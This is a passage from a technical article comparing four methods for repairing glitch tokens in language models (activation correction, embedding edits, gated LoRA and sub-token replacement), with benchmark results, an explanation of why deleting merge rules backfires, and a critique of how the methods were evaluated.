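GlitchProber corrects the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. For a glitch token, it adds a constant β to the activations of units that exceed 1 for more than 99% of sampled normal tokens, and divides the activations of units that never exceed 1 for those tokens by a constant α. With β = 1.5, a normally active unit at 0.2 rises to 1.7, and with α = 4, a normally quiet unit at 6 falls to 1.5.

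Using those two values for every model repaired 36.79% of the glitch tokens on average. Calculating the constants from each model's activations raised the average to 50.06%. The researchers adjusted only the small network in each layer, since changing attention might disturb the relations between tokens. They also avoided the layers nearest the output, where adjustments made the repair less effective.

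The method needs software that can intercept activations in every layer it corrects, and it can lower benchmark scores and slow the model down. In Zhang and colleagues' own test on Llama 2, MMLU fell from 45.3% to 41.7%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Fan and colleagues saw little change in four of five models, but Yi-6B-Chat's score fell from 40.71% to 11.22%. A simple implementation cut the speed of Llama 2 from 66.3 to 11.8 tokens per second. In later tests by Tang and colleagues, GlitchProber added only about 9% to the response time, so the simple implementation probably caused much of that slowdown.

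GlitchEdit changes the token's embedding instead. Tang and colleagues call it training-free because it uses no gradient steps. It mixes the glitch token's embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, tries mixing weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and keeps an edit only if the token then passes a behavioural test. For example, mixing a glitch token at (0.3, 0.1) equally with a neighbour at (0.9, 0.5) gives (0.6, 0.3).

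Such a mix can move the embedding into a region that the later layers handle well, but the neighbours contain no information about what this token means or how to spell it. If a single neighbour received all the weight, the model would process the token as if it were that neighbour. The edit doesn't slow the model down. In a model with tied embeddings, it also changes the token's output score.

GlitchCleaner trains small additions to the weights that are active only when a prompt contains a known glitch token. In each chosen layer, Fan and colleagues modify two weight matrices with a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA):

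W′ = W + λ (α/r) A B

The original matrix W stays fixed. A and B are narrow trainable matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, and α is a scaling factor. Both r and α are 4, so α/r is 1. The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a glitch token on the list and 0 otherwise.

In Llama 2 7B, each original matrix has about 45 million numbers, while the A and B added to it have 60,416 together. Twenty such pairs, two in each of ten layers, add 1.2 million numbers, or about 0.02% of the model.

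The model runs exactly as before unless the gate opens. The added branch then affects the whole prompt, so one glitch token in a long document changes how the model processes all the surrounding text. Fan and colleagues found little effect on average benchmark scores, with GSM8K going from 31.43% to 31.04% and MMLU from 50.77% to 51.06%. Llama 2 ran about 5% slower.

### Why deleting merge rules backfires

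All of these methods require access to the model's internals. A provider that has already tested and deployed a model may not want to alter it, and changing the tokenizer looks simpler. If the merge that produces a glitch token were removed, the model would receive ordinary sub-tokens instead.

Tang and colleagues tried this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B. They deleted the last merge rule of every glitch token, encoded the whole vocabulary again and repeated their tests of copying, spelling and character counting. In Llama, the deletions repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, the total went up:

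| Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Failed before deletion | 22,026 | 17.17% |
| Repaired | about 8,110 | 6.32% |
| Newly broken | about 10,340 | 8.06% |
| Failed after deletion | about 24,250 | 18.91% |

The failure rate in Qwen also rose, from 11.86% to 12.74%.

Deleting merges causes this damage because longer tokens also depend on them. "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. Without the merge rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails on that version.

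Deleting more merge rules broke more normal tokens at every step in both Llama and Qwen. When Tang and colleagues also removed the merges behind a glitch token's two parts, the repair rate fell to 33.14% in Llama but rose to 44.23% in Qwen. When they went one level further, the rate rose in Llama and fell in Qwen.

Scaffold-BPE avoids this problem by keeping scaffold tokens as intermediate steps. GlitchPatch applies a similar idea to a finished model. The original tokenizer runs with all its merges, and a separate program then replaces the IDs of known glitch tokens in the result with sub-tokens. "Infrastructure" has a different ID from "rastructure", so it passes through unchanged.

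This approach depends on the model's ability to read unusual splits. Tang and colleagues cite *Broken Tokens?*, a 2025 paper by Zheng and colleagues, as evidence that models can tolerate them without retraining. That tolerance has limits, as "Infrastructure" shows, so the choice of sub-tokens matters. According to the title of a 2026 paper by Ghosh and Jyothi, language models also "are not equally robust" to such splits across languages.

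### How GlitchPatch chooses the sub-tokens

For each glitch token, GlitchPatch treats the boundaries between bytes as points on a line. It connects two points if a normal token covers exactly the bytes between them. Every route from the first point to the last is then a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string and could replace the glitch token.

Suppose the normal tokens that fit inside "fortawesome" are "fort", "for", "t", "awesome", "awe" and "some". There are two ways to spell the first half and two ways to spell the second, which makes four routes. The program can use pieces other than those that BPE merged to create the token. If it could use only the merged pieces, it would have repaired 73.82% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B instead of 87.50%.

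Testing every route would take too long, so the program first ranks them with a rough score:

J = Σ f(v) + 0.5 Σ f(u, v) + 0.02 Δ

Here f(v) is the share of three short tests that a sub-token fails, f(u, v) is the share that a pair of neighbouring sub-tokens fails, and Δ is the number of tokens that the replacement adds. A lower score is better. If all the sub-tokens pass on their own but "fort" followed by "awesome" fails one of the three tests, that replacement scores 0.5 × 0.33 + 0.02, or about 0.19. If neither pair in "fort" + "awe" + "some" fails any test, this longer replacement scores 0.04.

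The eight best routes go on to fuller tests. A route must pass one test each of copying, spelling and counting. The program then compares it with the original token on 12 more prompts:

U = N_fixed / 12 − 2 N_broken / m − 0.02 Δ / 8

N_fixed is the number of prompts the route fixes, N_broken is the number it breaks, and m is the number the original token passed. Suppose the original token passed 8 of the 12 prompts. A route that fixes three prompts, breaks none and adds two tokens has U = 0.245. A route that fixes all four failures but breaks one earlier success and adds one token has U = 0.08. The program chooses the first route because a broken prompt counts for more than a fixed one.

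The winner must have a U above 0.05 and pass four final prompts. If it fails any of them, the program keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up, because repeated attempts would make a poor route more likely to pass by luck. The program stores successful replacements in a table and from then on only has to look up IDs.

Some tokens have no route. A single-byte token can't be split, so GlitchPatch would not help with the carriage return and tab in GPT-2. A two-byte token can be split only if the model handles both bytes well. In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 of the 29,451 glitch tokens (5%) had no usable route. The repair rate was 85.4% for tokens with one to three routes and 98.7% for those with more than 50.

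It also can't stop a model from producing a glitch token of its own accord, because it changes only the input.

### The ten-model comparison

Tang and colleagues tested all four repairs on ten open-weight models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 tokens. A token counted as repaired only if it passed the copying, spelling and counting tests. The last column comes from a separate test on five of the models.

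| Method | Average repair rate | Normal tokens broken, all models | Average build time | Added response time | Accuracy on practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | – | – | 45.2% |
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 hours | about 9.2% | 46.8% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 hours | none | 51.9% |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 hours | about 1% | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 hours | under 0.1% | 67.8% |

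The build times are for eight A100 graphics processors. The ten models together have about 1.58 million normal tokens, so even 713 broken tokens is a rate of less than 0.05%.

GlitchPatch leads in nearly every column, but these results come from a preprint, and several of its authors also developed GlitchEdit. They ran the competing methods themselves and got much lower figures than the original ones. Fan and colleagues' paper reported an average of 86.88% for GlitchCleaner, slightly above GlitchPatch's result here. On Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies tested, GlitchCleaner scored 95.09% in Fan and colleagues' paper and 68.07% in the preprint.

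The original figure for GlitchCleaner probably overstates how well it works. Fan and colleagues trained the added branch on the same glitch tokens and prompt wording they had used to find the failures, and they describe no separate set of test prompts. It is reasonable to train on the tokens that need repair, but success with one familiar prompt doesn't show that the model can use them elsewhere.

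Tang and colleagues used different prompts and three tasks instead of one. The extra tasks don't seem to explain the gap, because GlitchCleaner still averaged just 68.3% when they counted only tokens that had failed the copying task.

Tang and colleagues' version of GlitchCleaner may also differ from the original. Fan and colleagues' gate stays closed when a prompt contains no known glitch token, so the method should not break any normal token tested on its own. Tang and colleagues nevertheless counted 713 broken normal tokens and suggest that the added branch "may produce small activations on non-target tokens". Either their gate works differently, or their test prompts also contained known glitch tokens. An independent comparison using the original code would be more convincing.

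The zero for GlitchPatch arises because its replacement table contains no normal tokens, so the model receives the same input as before when the researchers test one. In a more informative experiment, they asked about ordinary words in sentences that also contained a repaired glitch token. Across 1,500 questions on three models, GlitchPatch turned six wrong answers into right ones and seven right answers into wrong ones, so splitting the glitch token hardly affected how the models handled the words around it.

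The repair-rate test also favours GlitchPatch because it chooses its sub-tokens with prompts about copying, spelling and counting, and the test uses the same three tasks with different wording. The practical tasks are fairer because they were new to all four methods. In these, the models had to answer a question about something with a glitch token in its name, copy a full sentence, or complete code that used the token as an identifier. The methods ranked in the same order, and GlitchPatch beat GlitchCleaner by 9.9 points. All four repairs also made the models less likely to give unsafe answers to harmful requests that contained glitch tokens.

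After the best repair, the models still got about a third of the practical tasks wrong. It's hard to say how many of these errors are due to glitch tokens, because there is no comparable score for names and identifiers made of well-trained tokens. Some questions must also be difficult for other reasons, such as obscure subjects.

A repair would make no difference to most ordinary requests. In four general benchmarks, only 1.9% of the items contained a token that had failed any of the tests. Across the ten models, GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 489 items, which corrected five answers and made two correct answers wrong. The share of items containing a failed token was highest for programming problems, at 7.6%, so a repair would probably help a coding assistant more than a general chatbot.

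### Choosing by access

GlitchPatch is a sensible first choice even for a developer who has the weights, because deleting a replacement from its table completely reverses the change. An embedding edit or a GlitchCleaner branch can then handle the tokens that have no usable replacement. However, the table is specific to one version of a model, so the developer has to rebuild it after any fine-tuning.

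GlitchPatch also needs an interface that accepts token IDs. Someone who can send only text would have to change the string itself, for example by writing "fort awesome" with a space. That may be fine in a question but not in a password or a line of code.

| Access | First option | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and training run | Match the text and preprocessing, re-encode the vocabulary, do a small test run and remove fragments | Doesn't help a model that already exists |
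| Weights | GlitchPatch, then GlitchEdit or GlitchCleaner for tokens without a usable route | Changes to the model require new tests of its general ability |
| Input, as token IDs | GlitchPatch | Can't repair single-byte tokens |
| Input, as text only | Respell the string or filter it out | Changes what the user wrote |
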